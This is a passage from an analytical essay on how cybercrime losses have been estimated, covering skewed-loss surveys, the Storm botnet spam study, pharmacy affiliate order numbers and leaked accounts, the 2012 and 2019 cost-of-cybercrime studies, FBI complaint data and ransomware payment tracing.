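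These shares are accurate only if the Pareto model fits. A Pareto distribution does not allow for households that own nothing or are in debt, as some real ones do. Another of the slides puts the actual ratio for US wealth at 4.3, and a one-parameter curve fitted to that ratio would give the richest 1% well over half the wealth, far more than they have. A high ratio is therefore a reason to look at the largest answers, but it doesn't show exactly how much of the total they supply.

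### Two answers worth $37 billion

The largest single error the paper describes comes from a well-run survey. In 1983 the US Federal Reserve sponsored a study of household wealth that recorded one man as owning a business worth $200 million. He had a statistical weight of 5,000, meaning he stood for 5,000 households, so his business added $1 trillion to the estimate of American wealth, about 10% of the total. When interviewers went back to him in 1986, they found that the business was worth $2 million and that the original interviewer had written down the wrong amount.

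Avery and colleagues report that the correction cut the share of wealth held by the richest 0.5% by 8 percentage points. The corrected share for 1983 was 24.3%, slightly below the 24.6% of 1963. *Concentrated Wealth Poses Threat*, a Los Angeles Times opinion article that apparently relied on the uncorrected data, had already described the most dramatic rise in wealth concentration in recent recorded history.

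The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, came close to a similar error with identity theft. Its *2006 Identity Theft Survey Report* (2007) used 4,917 telephone interviews to estimate that 8.3 million American adults had discovered in 2005 that they were victims. It put the thieves' gains at an average of $1,882 per theft, or $15.6 billion in all. That total excludes two answers. One respondent claimed a loss of $999,999, but the interview record showed that the loss was of stolen intellectual property. Another, who did seem to be a victim of identity theft, claimed $485,000, which did not fit the rest of the interview record.

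Florêncio and Herley calculate that the two answers together would have added $37.3 billion and more than tripled the total. The first clearly didn't belong, but the second is debatable. The FTC disclosed in a footnote that keeping the second would have raised the total to $27.9 billion, an increase of $12.3 billion.

Even without them, a few people accounted for much of the reported loss. The FTC published percentiles, so we can check this without the Pareto model. The top 5% of victims each reported losing at least $13,000, and the next 5% at least $6,000. The top tenth therefore contributed at least 0.05 × $13,000 + 0.05 × $6,000 = $950 to the average of $1,882, or about half.

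Florêncio and Herley overstate how small the FTC's sample of losses was. It included 559 people, not the roughly 181 they infer from the 3.7% victimization rate, because the FTC also used the losses of people who had been victims since 2001. The top 1% of that sample is still only five or six people.

Gartner's phishing survey had fewer victims. It covered more than 4,500 American adults, and Virus Bulletin's *$3.2 billion lost in phishing attacks in 2007* (2007) reported that 3.3% of those who had received phishing emails lost money. At most about 150 respondents can have been victims. Gartner multiplied an average loss of $886 by an estimated 3.6 million victims to get $3.2 billion. Its press release, carried by PresseBox, gives a median loss of $200. The mean is 4.4 times the median, which on the Pareto model puts more than half of the losses on 1% of victims, or one or two people in this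 sample. The research firm Javelin's $367 million estimate for phishing, from a 2003 survey, seems to depend on even fewer victims, about three of 4,000 respondents.

Florêncio and Herley list three FTC totals for identity theft to show that the instability is real, but these are weaker evidence than they look. The totals are $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. The reference for the 2008 figure leads to Javelin, not the FTC. The 2004 figure comes from the FTC's 2003 survey, which used a different method from the one behind the 2006 figure. In the 2003 survey, interviewers recorded losses in ranges, analysts used the midpoints, and a theft from a joint account counted in full for each holder. The FTC also kept every outlier. In 2007 it warned that it could not tell how much of the fall between the first two totals was real.

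A fairer comparison uses two surveys of the same year. For 2005, the FTC estimated losses at $15.6 billion, and InformationWeek's *ID Fraud Losses Drop By $6.4 Billion* (2007) gives Javelin's estimate as $55.7 billion. Interviewers for each survey telephoned about 5,000 people. Javelin's loss estimate was more than three times the FTC's, although the two found similar rates of victimization. The FTC's rate was 3.7% for 2005, and Javelin's was the same for 2006. When a Gartner analyst argued that the FTC's figures were too low, the reply, reported in SC Magazine's *Gartner analyst identity theft a bigger problem than FTC study indicates*, was that a few respondents can have a large effect on the results of any survey of this type.

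### Rare crimes and false victims

Wealth surveys at least get a useful answer from nearly every household. If a crime affects 2% of people, a survey of 1,000 has only 20 victims whose answers can be used to estimate the average loss. If losses are as unequal as wealth, the worst-hit 5% of victims, in this case one person, account for 48% of the money.

Rarity also magnifies any difference in who agrees to take part. Suppose researchers contact 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are victims. Half of the victims are keen to talk about it and respond, against a tenth of everyone else. The researchers then hear from 1,000 victims and 9,800 others and conclude that 9.3% of people are victims, when the truth is 2%. For rare crimes in general,

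estimated rate ≈ true rate × (response rate of victims ÷ response rate of others)

Florêncio and Herley think this happened to Gartner, whose survey put the rate of phishing victims ten times as high as three estimates made without surveys, including Florêncio and Herley's own. The comparison suggests that something went wrong, but it doesn't show why. Surveys can also undercount victims, for instance when people feel too ashamed of a scam to discuss it with a stranger.

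False positives could produce the same gap. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% will claim to be victims of almost anything, half of the reported victims are imaginary. The problem may be worse for phishing. A 2008 survey by the US Department of Justice suggested that about 0.2% of people had responded to a phishing message or call and become victims of identity theft. In a sample of 1,000, that is two people, while a 1% rate of false claims would add ten false claimants, or five for every real victim. A larger sample doesn't help, because the number of false claimants grows with it.

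Most people who wrongly report a loss need not be lying. Some will count a dispute with an online seller as fraud, or remember something from three years ago as happening last year. Their mistakes matter so much because non-victims far outnumber victims. In a sample with 10 victims and 990 non-victims, a 1% error rate in both groups adds about ten false victims and removes an average of only 0.1 real ones.

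### Honest surveys usually come out too low

Nearly every error described so far pushes the estimate up. But if everyone tells the truth, a small survey of very unequal losses will usually give too low a figure. A sample of 1,000 people will probably miss the few people in the population with the largest losses, so its average will be below the true one. Occasionally a sample includes one of them, and the estimate is then far too high. These errors average out over many surveys.

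In the Pareto model, the proportion of honest surveys that fall below the true average approaches 1 ÷ (α−1) as samples grow. This is 76% at α = 2.32, 88% at 2.13 and 95% at 2.05. If losses are as concentrated as US wealth, a typical survey with 20 victims gives an average about 30% too low, and one with 1,000 victims is still about 10% too low. The claim that one victim in 20 supplies half of the estimate is roughly true on average, but that average depends heavily on the few surveys that happen to include an enormous loss. In a typical survey, the largest answer supplies about a fifth of the estimate.

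War deaths are an extreme example of the same effect. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) estimates that the true average death toll of a war is three to four times the average of the recorded conflicts, and that 96% of conflicts with more than 10,000 victims fall below the true average. War deaths are distributed far more unequally than wealth, so this factor should not be applied to fraud.

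The 1983 wealth survey is the best evidence that the downward error matters in practice, because it contained errors of about a trillion dollars in both directions. The misrecorded business caused the upward error, and the downward error came from an ordinary random sample of 3,824 households. According to Avery and colleagues, 18 of these households should have come from the richest 0.5%, but only 7 did. Even after the researchers gave extra weight to respondents in the top 1%, the random sample understated total wealth by more than $1 trillion. Chance and rich people's reluctance to take part may each explain some of the shortfall. Household surveys had long found less wealth than the accounts of banks and other institutions implied.

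We can't tell from the method alone whether a survey will overestimate or underestimate. Surveys have tended to underestimate wealth, which nearly everyone can report on and which institutions also record. For a crime like phishing, false reports and keen respondents can easily outweigh the true cases, so I expect the published figures to be too high more often than not. Identity theft is common enough that surveys could err in either direction.

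An analyst who routinely deletes outliers gets a steadier estimate of the wrong quantity, because real losses can be enormous. In the commercial dataset that CISA reviewed, the average loss was nearly a hundred times the median. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) found a similar pattern in the number of people whose personal data each breach exposed. The chance that a breach exposes more than V people falls roughly as V^(−0.7), which in the notation used here is α = 1.7. When α is below 2, the model has no finite average, and the largest breaches account for most of the total however many one collects.

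### What a survey can still measure

Adam Shostack, a security expert who worked with Florêncio and Herley at Microsoft, offered a small defence of surveys. In his post *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys*, he distinguished questions about what people know, such as a firm's security budget, from questions about what they think, such as how they will vote. Both kinds can produce useful answers. The defence is limited, because Shostack doubted that anyone could do much with the average number of security staff at five unrelated companies. But it does fit the identity theft surveys, which agreed fairly well on whether people had been victims, something respondents mostly know, and disagreed about how much the thief had taken. In a comment below the post, one of the paper's authors agreed that surveys "done right are a great tool".

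The first step in surveying losses or wealth accurately is to oversample the few people with the largest amounts. The 1983 wealth survey added 438 high-income households, chosen with the help of tax records, to its random sample. This raised the estimate of total net worth by more than 15%. A random sample alone would have needed almost 200,000 households to include as many from the top 0.5%. The Federal Reserve kept this two-part design, which Kennickell (2015) describes three decades later in *Lining Up*.

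The method has limits even for wealth. Only a tenth of the high-income people the researchers approached agreed to take part, and the richest respondent had $86 million, well below the fortunes of the 400 people on the Forbes rich list. Cybercrime researchers have no equivalent of the tax file that they could use to identify people likely to have large losses before interviewing them. Bank records or insurance claims might work for some crimes, but they would miss victims who never told a bank or an insurer.

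Researchers also need to check the largest claims with the people who made them. Reading the interview record was enough to expose the $999,999 answer in the FTC survey, but not the $200 million mistake in the wealth survey. Staff had reviewed that entry thoroughly and left it alone because the rest of the interview looked sound, and only a second interview revealed the mistake. Calling back the people who reported the five or ten largest losses costs little compared with thousands of interviews, and it could distinguish a real loss from an invented one, which no statistical rule for outliers can do. Where doubt remains, the report can give the total both with and without the answer, as the FTC did.

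Publishing the median helps readers see how concentrated the losses are, and the FTC also published the 90th and 95th percentiles. But the median shows what an ordinary victim can expect to lose, and it can't replace the mean in a calculation of total losses. Multiplying the FTC's median of $500 by 8.3 million victims gives about $4 billion, roughly a quarter of the published total, because it treats the largest losses as if they were typical ones.

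These precautions were still uncommon years later. *Sizing cybercrime* (2015), a review of commercial and academic studies, found a lack of reliable and consistent data over time and again warned against relying on surveys with dubious methods. Large official surveys of victims avoid some of the problems, but they need very large samples to measure rare crimes. The Justice Department's 2008 survey had 56,480 respondents, enough for a reasonable estimate of identity theft, which affected up to 5% of people. Phishing victims were 25 times rarer, so Florêncio and Herley calculate that an equally accurate estimate of phishing would take more than a million respondents, and several million if phishing losses were spread more unequally among victims than credit card fraud losses.

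## Counting criminals' income from their own records, 2008–2019

A survey of a rare crime can need a million respondents to find victims, but criminals who run online shops already have records of everyone who paid them. Between 2008 and 2012, researchers found several ways to read these records or infer their contents. Most of the businesses they studied took in millions of dollars a year, and the largest took in tens of millions.

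### One botnet's sales

In 2008 newspapers quoted Joshua Corman of IBM as saying that spam from Storm was earning "millions and millions of dollars every day". Storm was a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured its sales from inside the network.

Storm's controllers passed their orders through relay machines to the computers that sent the spam. The researchers deliberately infected eight of their own computers, which Storm then used as relays. As each order came through, the researchers replaced the address of the advertised pharmacy with that of a copy they ran. People received the same spam as they would have anyway. Visitors to the copy could fill a basket with pills, but the checkout page only returned an error, so nobody paid.

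| Step | Number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy messages sent over 26 days | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Messages that mail servers accepted | about 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

The visit count excludes security companies' automated link checkers, which made most of the requests to the site. About one message in 12 million led to an attempted purchase.

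The 28 baskets were worth $2,731.88. Storm sent pharmacy spam on 19 of the 26 days, and the eight relays served roughly 1.5% of its spamming machines, so

$2,731.88 ÷ 19 days ÷ 0.015 ≈ $9,600 a day

Kanich and colleagues rounded this to $9,500 a day, or about $3.5 million a year if Storm sent pharmacy spam every day. They called that assumption "admittedly dangerous". Averaging over all 26 days instead gives about $2.6 million a year. With so few sales, chance could easily have made the number 19 or 40, which would change the $3.5 million estimate to $2.4 million or $5 million.

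Even so, the measurement was precise enough to test the IBM claim. At $2 million a day, the researchers would have seen about 5,900 attempted purchases instead of 28.

### Reading sales from order numbers

Storm was only one advertiser. Most illegal pharmacies worked through *affiliate programmes*, in which a central business ran the shop, took the payments and shipped the pills. Independent advertisers, including spammers, brought in customers for a commission.

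All of a programme's orders went through the same system, and most shop software adds one to the order number for each new order. *Show Me the Money* (Kanich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) used this to count sales from outside. If a researcher's order on Monday is number 10,000 and another on Friday is number 12,001, other customers placed 2,000 orders in between.

The method works only if the order numbers count orders, so the researchers tested that assumption in several ways. They placed pairs of orders within ten seconds of each other and generally got consecutive numbers. One programme, Rx-Promotion, raised its number by two for each order, so they halved its figures. Where a programme accepted both Visa and MasterCard, a MasterCard order got a number between those of the Visa orders placed before and after it.

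The researchers also considered whether the order numbers might come from a clock, in which case they would rise steadily regardless of sales. They strayed from a steady line by many hours' worth of orders. At a programme called GlavMed, advertisers had complained in an online forum about unpaid commissions and listed the orders concerned. Those 122 order numbers went back to 2008 and fitted the researchers' own sequence, which rose more slowly from 2009 as GlavMed lost customers. The researchers left out six of the 324 order numbers in all because they did not fit.

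In early 2011 seven pharmacy programmes were receiving more than 82,000 orders a month. Three sellers of pirated software were receiving another 37,000.

To estimate revenue from the number of orders, the researchers needed an average price per order. EvaPharmacy, one of the seven programmes, kept its product pictures on hacked servers, and the owner of one of them shared its logs. From the pictures that customers' browsers loaded, the researchers worked out which drug had gone into each of about 3,000 baskets. They then weighted the price of the cheapest pack of each popular drug by how often customers chose that drug. This gave average orders of $57 to $95, depending on the pharmacy, and total revenue of about $5.9 million a month for the seven programmes. Other assumptions about price gave monthly totals from $3.9 million to $8.4 million.

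### The sellers' own books

The researchers could immediately check their outside estimate of $57 an order against leaked payment records for Rx-Promotion, which showed revenue of $609,000 over 27 days in 2010. At the estimated 385 orders a day, that was about $58 an order.

This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because errors in the two inputs can cancel out in the total. Kanich and colleagues suspected that both inputs were wrong, in opposite directions. Some orders must have failed when the bank refused the card, so true sales were lower than the order numbers implied. Many customers probably bought more than one cheap pack, so the true price was higher than they had assumed. Only a record of individual orders can reveal such errors.

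Such records appeared after the owners of rival programmes fell out and hacked each other. McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *PharmaLeaks* (2012), obtained the databases of GlavMed and its sister programme SpamIt, and a more limited set of sales records from Rx-Promotion. The data covered nearly 1.5 million paid orders worth more than $185 million. To check for forgery, the researchers looked for the test purchases they had made from all three programmes in earlier studies, and found every one, with the correct details. Commission payments also generally matched the sales credited to each advertiser.

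The researchers could now measure the errors in the order-number method. At GlavMed, between 7% and 17% of order numbers had no matching order in the database, because the customer had given up or a fraud check had stopped the order. At SpamIt, the share was 13% to 28%. Another 8% to 12% of the recorded orders never shipped because the payment failed. McCoy and colleagues concluded that true sales were 8% to 35% below the method's estimate. The 8% appears to be a slip, since losing 7% of orders and then 8% of the rest already removes 14%.

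The error in price was larger. The average completed order was $115 at GlavMed and $135 at SpamIt, but the outside estimate for GlavMed was based on $57. If the average was still $115 in early 2011, correcting both errors raises GlavMed's estimated revenue from $1.0 million a month to between $1.5 million and $1.8 million. Using the Storm study's figure of $100 an order would have given totals within 6% of GlavMed's true revenue and 13% of SpamIt's over the four years, because that price was too low by about as much as the order count was too high.

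The first estimate for GlavMed was quite inaccurate, but anyone who uses the method now knows roughly how large the error was and in which direction. Nobody has been able to measure the error in the theft rates that Detica assumed.

The databases also avoid a problem that surveys have with very unequal amounts. The top tenth of advertisers brought in between 75% and 90% of each programme's revenue. Half of GlavMed's advertisers earned less than about $300 a year in commission, while the most successful advertiser in the data earned $4.6 million. A survey of 20 spammers would almost certainly miss that person, but the programme's accounts include everyone it paid.

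The records also show that card processing was a bottleneck. Controlled drugs such as opioid painkillers brought in 48% of Rx-Promotion's revenue when it could take card payments for them. In May 2010 a complaint from Visa led an Icelandic bank to close the accounts that handled those payments. Replacement accounts in Azerbaijan did not open until August, and Rx-Promotion lost money in at least one month. During that time, more persuasive advertising for painkillers would have earned it very little, because it had no reliable way to charge for them.

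### From $6 million to $24 million a month

Anderson and colleagues used this work in their 2012 study of the cost of cybercrime. They started from the $6 million a month for seven programmes and corrected it with the leaked accounts, using an average of $125 an order. They did not print the whole calculation, but their result fits the following arithmetic:

82,000 orders × 78% completed × $125 ≈ $8 million a month

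The 78% is the share that produces their figure, and it lies within the range found in the databases. They then judged that these programmes made up at least a third of the trade, which put total revenue at no more than

$8 million × 3 = $24 million a month, or $288 million a year

There is less evidence for multiplying by three than for the earlier steps. Five of the seven programmes accounted for two-thirds of the pharmacy sites advertised in spam, so a factor of 1.5 might have been enough for email alone. The rest of the factor allows for pharmacies that found customers through search engines.

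The $24 million allowance could be too small. McCoy and colleagues cite a rival estimate by Leontiadis and colleagues, who studied manipulated search results and estimated over 640,000 orders a month, worth $80 million at $125 each. This seems too high, because GlavMed and SpamIt together completed only about 38,000 orders a month, or 6% of that total. But the leaked accounts cover only three programmes and the size of the rest of the trade is uncertain, so $24 million is a reasonable allowance, not a strict ceiling.

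Anderson and colleagues took their figure for fake antivirus software directly from gang records, without scaling it up. The scam starts with a pop-up warning that the user's computer is infected. If the user agrees to a scan, the program disables any real antivirus software and keeps demanding payment until the user pays. Brett Stone-Gross and colleagues had gained access to the databases of three gangs, which recorded how many installations led to a sale and at what price. Together, the three gangs earned $97 million a year between 2008 and 2010.

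Anderson and colleagues entered the three gangs' $97 million as the world total, reasoning that the biggest gangs usually take most of the money. That is plausible, given how unequal earnings were in the pharmacy trade. But if the three gangs had only a third of the market, the total would be $291 million.

### A table without a total

Few crimes leave records as good as these. The 2012 study, which Britain's Ministry of Defence requested after the Detica report, put strong and weak figures in the same table and marked many of the doubtful ones. Anderson and colleagues called crimes that owed their existence to the internet "genuine" cybercrime, and crimes that the internet had substantially changed, such as card fraud, "transitional". They listed old crimes like tax fraud separately. They also gave botnets and other shared tools their own part of the table, to avoid counting the same costs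 again under every crime that used them.

| Row | World, per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "Stranded traveller" emails | $10 million | One email company's support reports, scaled up |
| Fake antivirus | $97 million | Three gangs' databases |
| Fake escrow sites | $200 million | Number of sites and assumed sales |
| Unlicensed pharmacies | $288 million | Order numbers, leaked accounts and a threefold allowance |
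| Advance-fee fraud | $1 billion | A guess for Britain, multiplied by 20 |
| Online card fraud | $4.2 billion | British bank figures, multiplied by 20 |
| Hijacked company phone systems | $5.0 billion | Survey of industry experts |
| Users' costs of cleaning infected computers | $10 billion | A rough British figure, multiplied by 20 |
| Companies' general defences | $10 billion | A guess at the order of magnitude |

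Symbols in each row showed which kinds of cost the figure covered. Other marks could flag the figure as probably too high, probably too low or highly uncertain. The accompanying text usually gave enough detail for a reader to redo the calculation.

In the stranded traveller scam, for instance, a thief breaks into someone's email account and writes to their friends, claiming to have been robbed abroad and to need perhaps $1,900 for the hotel. One email company's records suggested one or two payments a day. The study multiplied by five for the main platforms and by two for unreported cases:

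1.5 × $1,900 × 365 × 5 × 2 ≈ $10 million a year

The researchers called the doubling "fairly arbitrary". A reader who thinks only one victim in twenty complained can replace the 2 with 20 and get about $100 million.

The same openness lets readers spot a probable mistake in the estimate for escrow scams, in which the buyer of a non-existent car pays a sham company that promises to hold the money until delivery. The study assumed about 100 such sites, with the better fraudsters selling a car a week and victims losing around $10,000 each. That comes to $52 million a year, about a quarter of the $200 million in the table.

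No usable data existed on advance-fee fraud, in which victims pay a small sum to release a large one that doesn't exist. A published figure of £150 million for British losses in 2003 came from a 2001 press release. Anderson and colleagues picked $50 million to avoid leaving a gap, and admitted that they had "no real evidence to support it". They suspected it was too high, but marked it in the table as probably too low.

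Multiplying this guess by 20 made advance-fee fraud the largest crime in the "genuine" section. The British figures in that section add up to about $164 million, of which $50 million is the guess about advance-fee fraud and another $50 million is what banks spent on protection. The researchers were right not to print totals, because a total would have hidden that about three-fifths of this amount did not measure observed crime.

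The pharmacy data allowed a rare test of scaling by GDP. British customers placed about 3% of orders in one dataset and 6% in another, close to the assumed 5%, so the rule worked fairly well for Britain. But Americans placed about 75% of GlavMed and SpamIt orders, roughly three times their country's share of the world economy, so scaling up American sales by GDP would have given an estimate roughly three times the true total.

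Anderson and colleagues thought their figures had the right order of magnitude and were often within a factor of two, but "not much beyond that". This seems fair for estimates such as the one for fake antivirus, but it is optimistic for advance-fee fraud.

### Thirty million machines, or three million

Counting infected computers instead of money can also produce large errors. When Dutch police shut down a botnet called Bredolab in 2010, reports said it had infected 30 million machines in about two years. Anderson and colleagues put the real number at around 3 million.

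The larger number most likely came from counting internet addresses. Many internet providers give a customer's computer a new address from time to time, so one infected machine that uses ten addresses is counted as ten machines. Counting addresses can also miss infections, because several computers in an office or university often share an address. In the Storm study, the busiest address belonged to a university network and was shared by 19 separate infections.

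Two independent methods gave similar estimates of the number of infected computers in Britain. Microsoft's removal tool cleaned about 500,000 British computers in the first half of 2010, which suggested just over a million for the year. A Dutch study estimated that about 6% of Britain's 19 million broadband subscribers, or 1.1 million, had infected machines. This agreement is more convincing than a single large count because the two methods are unlikely to share the same error.

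### What criminals earn and what defence costs

The 2012 study's best-known comparison is between the $2.7 million profit that one spam botnet group made from selling pills and the more than $1 billion that the world spent on fighting spam. The two amounts differ in scope, because the spending covers everyone's protection against all kinds of spam.

A fairer comparison uses the whole pharmacy trade. Symantec estimated that pharmacies accounted for about 80% of spam in June 2010, and sales of filtering products were $1.31 billion, according to one market survey. On those figures, filtering pharmacy spam cost about $1 billion a year, while pharmacy sales were up to $288 million. The ratio is nearly four to one, instead of several hundred to one.

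Even a very high ratio would not show that the spending was wasteful, because filters are one reason spammers earn so little. In the Storm study, mail servers accepted fewer than a quarter of the pharmacy messages. Of those sent to test accounts, fewer than one in 10,000 reached an inbox at Gmail or Yahoo, and none did at Hotmail. Without filters, the spammers might have sold far more through the same botnet. To judge whether a company should spend less on filtering, we would need to know how many more sales spammers would make as a result.

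Anderson and colleagues made the broader claim that the indirect and defence costs of the new crimes were at least ten times what criminals earned. This claim relies heavily on the two $10 billion rows in the table. They based the cost of cleaning up infected computers on a 2007 American consumer survey whose reliability they called "highly questionable". Their British figure of $500 million is about $450 for each infected household, although security software removes many infections with little effort from the user. They set companies' costs at the same amount but wrote that they "don't know whether this is right".

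Criminals' income is better measured than the cost of defence. Defence probably cost more than criminals earned from the new crimes, since the estimate for antivirus software alone, $3.4 billion, exceeds the roughly $2.5 billion for all the "genuine" cybercrimes in the table. The pattern is reversed for older crimes. In Canada in 2003, crime cost victims $47 billion, while protection and the justice system cost $23 billion.

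The researchers concluded that governments should spend less on technical protection and more on catching offenders. In *Debunking cybercrime myths*, a Light Blue Touchpaper post about the study, they urged Britain to build up police cybercrime units instead of giving most of its cyber security budget to the intelligence agency GCHQ. The leaked pharmacy accounts offer some support for this, since stopping the top three to ten advertisers would have affected 25% to 40% of a programme's revenue. But both affiliate businesses were based in Russia. Anderson and colleagues complained that the Russian state did too little to help foreign investigators, and more money for British police would not have solved that problem.

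### What had changed by 2019

Seven years later, most of the same researchers repeated the study and found much the same pattern. Tax and welfare fraud still cost the typical citizen hundreds of dollars a year and payment fraud tens of dollars, while the new computer crimes cost tens of cents.

The main new finding was that about half of all property crime, by number of offences and by value, now took place online. In 2012 this was an inference from a British survey in which about 2% of people had suffered burglary, car theft or a similar crime and more than twice as many had suffered fraud. The survey did not separate online fraud from other kinds. Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* called the earlier figure a guess and said surveys in several countries had since confirmed it. In Britain, for example, Clayton reported 3.5 million fraud offences a year, similar to the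 number of thefts.

The evidence is better for the number of offences than for their value. An Australian survey suggested that cybercrime cost hundreds of dollars per person per year, while a project covering six European countries estimated €10. Clayton noted that the surveys had little consistency in their questions or methods. Differences between countries may explain some of the gap, but estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten can't show precisely what share of stolen money is stolen online.

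Several individual crimes had changed a great deal. Fake antivirus software had almost disappeared, while scams by callers pretending to offer technical support were growing quickly. Sales of unlicensed drugs and pirated software, music and films had fallen. Losses from hijacked phone systems had dropped from $4.96 billion to $3.88 billion, partly because calls had become cheaper. So a figure for one of these crimes can be sound when published and badly out of date a few years later.

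### What income leaves out

Criminals' income is also a poor guide to harm, even when the accounts are complete. Researchers who ordered hundreds of products from illegal pharmacies nearly always received something, and repeat customers supplied 38% of SpamIt's revenue. So people paid most of the $288 million for pills they wanted. The harm came from unsafe drugs, addiction and other things the accounts don't record, and in 2012 Anderson and colleagues knew of no systematic study of those harms.

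Other attacks do great damage without earning much. Clayton put the losses from WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive malware outbreaks in 2017, at perhaps $1 billion to $2 billion. State actors released NotPetya, and the companies it damaged were largely bystanders, so a count of criminals' income would miss nearly all of that harm. Early damage reports also need checking. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC first put its losses from one infection at $255 million and later cut the figure to $84 million.

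The 2012 table omits industrial espionage because the researchers found no reliable evidence of its extent or cost, so its absence does not mean the cost is zero. In 2019, Clayton concluded that there was still "no compelling evidence" about the level of losses. A spy who copies a design makes no sale that a researcher could observe, and the victim may never find out.

Extortion was also missing in 2012, and its later growth shows the risk of treating a gap in the data as reassuring. Anderson and colleagues argued that extortion was hard to get away with because victims and police could work together to follow the payment. That was a reasonable account of what limited the crime at the time. Cryptocurrencies then made payments easier to collect, and ransomware spread. Many cryptocurrency payments are public, so researchers could trace some of the ransoms, but they could not have predicted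 from earlier records of extortionists' income how much the crime would grow.

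## Complaints, national victim surveys and traced payments since 2015

Since about 2015, people estimating cybercrime have had better data than the surveys security companies published. Victims send complaints to government agencies, statisticians ask large samples of the public about online crime, and analysts trace cryptocurrency payments. Complaints and traced payments usually give totals that are too low because they include only what somebody reported or identified. Estimates from surveys of the public can be too high or too low. Several of the very large totals still in circulation come from multiplying a figure from one of these sources.

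### A million complaints

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports from anyone who believes they are a victim of online crime. According to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, victims filed 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and reported losing $20.877 billion, up 26% from $16.6 billion in 2024. Investment fraud made up $8.6 billion of the 2025 total and business email compromise $3.0 billion.

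Crime did not necessarily grow by 26%, because the total depends on three things:

reported losses = number of victims × share who report × average loss they report

The FBI can observe the average loss and the number of complaints, which is the number of victims multiplied by the share who report. When complaints rise, it can't tell from them alone whether there were more victims or a larger share of victims reported.

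Larger losses explain most of the longer trend. Between 2020 and 2025 complaints rose by 27%, while the average loss per complaint nearly quadrupled, from about $5,300 to $20,699. The FTC (2025) found a similar pattern in its own database of complaints from people aged 60 and over. From 2020 to 2024, the number who reported losing less than $10,000 rose by 39%, and the number who reported losing more than $100,000 rose by 351%, to 5,125. That last group filed 5% of the older victims' loss reports and accounted for 68% of the reported losses.

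Offenders may have become better at emptying people's savings, particularly through fake cryptocurrency investments. People with large losses may also have become more willing to report them. Reporting can change without any change in crime. Two economists whose work the FTC cites found that making a complaints website easier to use substantially increased the number of reports.

The FTC's database includes some complaints from the FBI's IC3, so adding the FTC's $12.8 billion for 2024 to the FBI's $16.6 billion would count some losses twice.

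Complaints miss most victims, but a single entry can still be far too high. *Responding to victimisation in a digital world*, a study of fraud and computer misuse reports in Wales, lists 11,874 reports with a median loss of £155, a mean of nearly £259,000 and a largest entry of £1 billion. The mean and standard deviation are consistent with three entries of £1 billion, which together would make up about 98% of the total. IC3 analysts review complaints where appropriate, adjust the losses and remove duplicates as far as they can. They also use an AI tag, which shows only that a complaint refers to AI.

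### Ransoms on a public ledger

Complaints can miss much of the harm from ransomware. Victims filed 3,611 ransomware complaints with IC3 in 2025 and reported losses of $32.3 million, or about $9,000 per complaint. The FBI calls the loss figure "artificially low". It normally leaves out lost business, time, wages, files and equipment, and the cost of hiring specialists to repair the damage. Some victims give no amount at all, and the total excludes companies that report directly to an FBI field office.

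Traced ransoms run to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Chainalysis, a company that sells blockchain analysis, counted about $814 million worldwide for 2024. That total and the FBI's figure for all ransomware losses cover different years and different parts of the world, but those differences can't explain such a large gap. If American victims paid only a quarter of the $814 million, their ransoms alone would be about six times the FBI's figure.

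Bitcoin and many other cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger, the *blockchain*. It shows the amount, the date and the addresses involved, which work like account numbers, but not the names of their owners. An analyst starts with an address known to belong to a ransomware gang, often from a ransom note that a victim or the police have shared, and then looks for other addresses with the same owner. If one payment draws on several addresses, for example, whoever sent it probably controlled them all. The analyst then adds up the payments these addresses received from outside the group and converts them to dollars.

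This count leaves out ransoms sent to addresses that nobody has yet linked to a gang. As more victims share ransom notes and police seize more servers, analysts identify more addresses and the totals for past years rise. Chainalysis first counted just under $350 million in ransoms for 2020, but a year later it had found $692 million. Its first count for 2021 was $602 million, which looked like a fall from 2020, but a year later that count had risen to $766 million. Comparing a first count for the latest year with a revised count for the year before can therefore show a false decline.

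Tracing can also overcount, for instance if an analyst mistakes a gang's transfers between its own wallets for new ransoms. Judging by these revisions, missing addresses are the bigger problem. Even a complete count would measure only criminal revenue.

Analysts can trace scam payments in the same way. *'What a fool I was'* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the documentary programme FRONTLINE, reports that the analysis firm TRM Labs found a single network running dozens of scams had taken in at least $800 million between January 2022 and September 2024. That is good evidence about one network, but using it to estimate the total for the whole trade would require knowing the network's share.

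### What national surveys can count

The Crime Survey for England and Wales has included questions on fraud and computer misuse since October 2015. Before the pandemic, interviewers visited a random sample of households and asked some 34,000 adults a year about the previous twelve months. Anyone who mentioned an incident answered detailed questions about it, and trained coders decided whether it was a crime and, if so, what kind.

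This design addresses two of the objections Florêncio and Herley raised in 2011. With a random sample and persistent interviewers, victims who are keen to take part are less likely to be overrepresented. The follow-up questions also screen out some people who were not victims, since someone who counts a late parcel as fraud has to describe what happened.

The survey is better at counting offences than at totalling losses, and it leaves out crimes against companies. It can also measure how many victims report; for example, roughly 13% of cyber-enabled frauds and 4% of computer misuse incidents were reported to the authorities in 2019–20. In *Victims of cybercrime in Europe*, Reep-van den Bergh and Junger (2018) also used representative surveys to estimate how common six types of cybercrime were, and aimed only for a "rough estimate".

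The US Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) does ask about money in its surveys of identity theft. *Estimating the costs of consumer-facing cybercrime* (Riek, Böhme and colleagues, 2016) summarises the results for 2014. More than 60,000 people took part and 7% had been victims, which implies over 4,000 victims. One false answer can therefore distort the estimate far less than in the FTC's 2006 survey, which had 559 losses. The BJS also published the mean loss, $1,343, and the median, $300, as Florêncio and Herley had asked. The mean is still 4.5 times the median, above the ratio of 3 that they treated as a warning.

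### One answer in Australia

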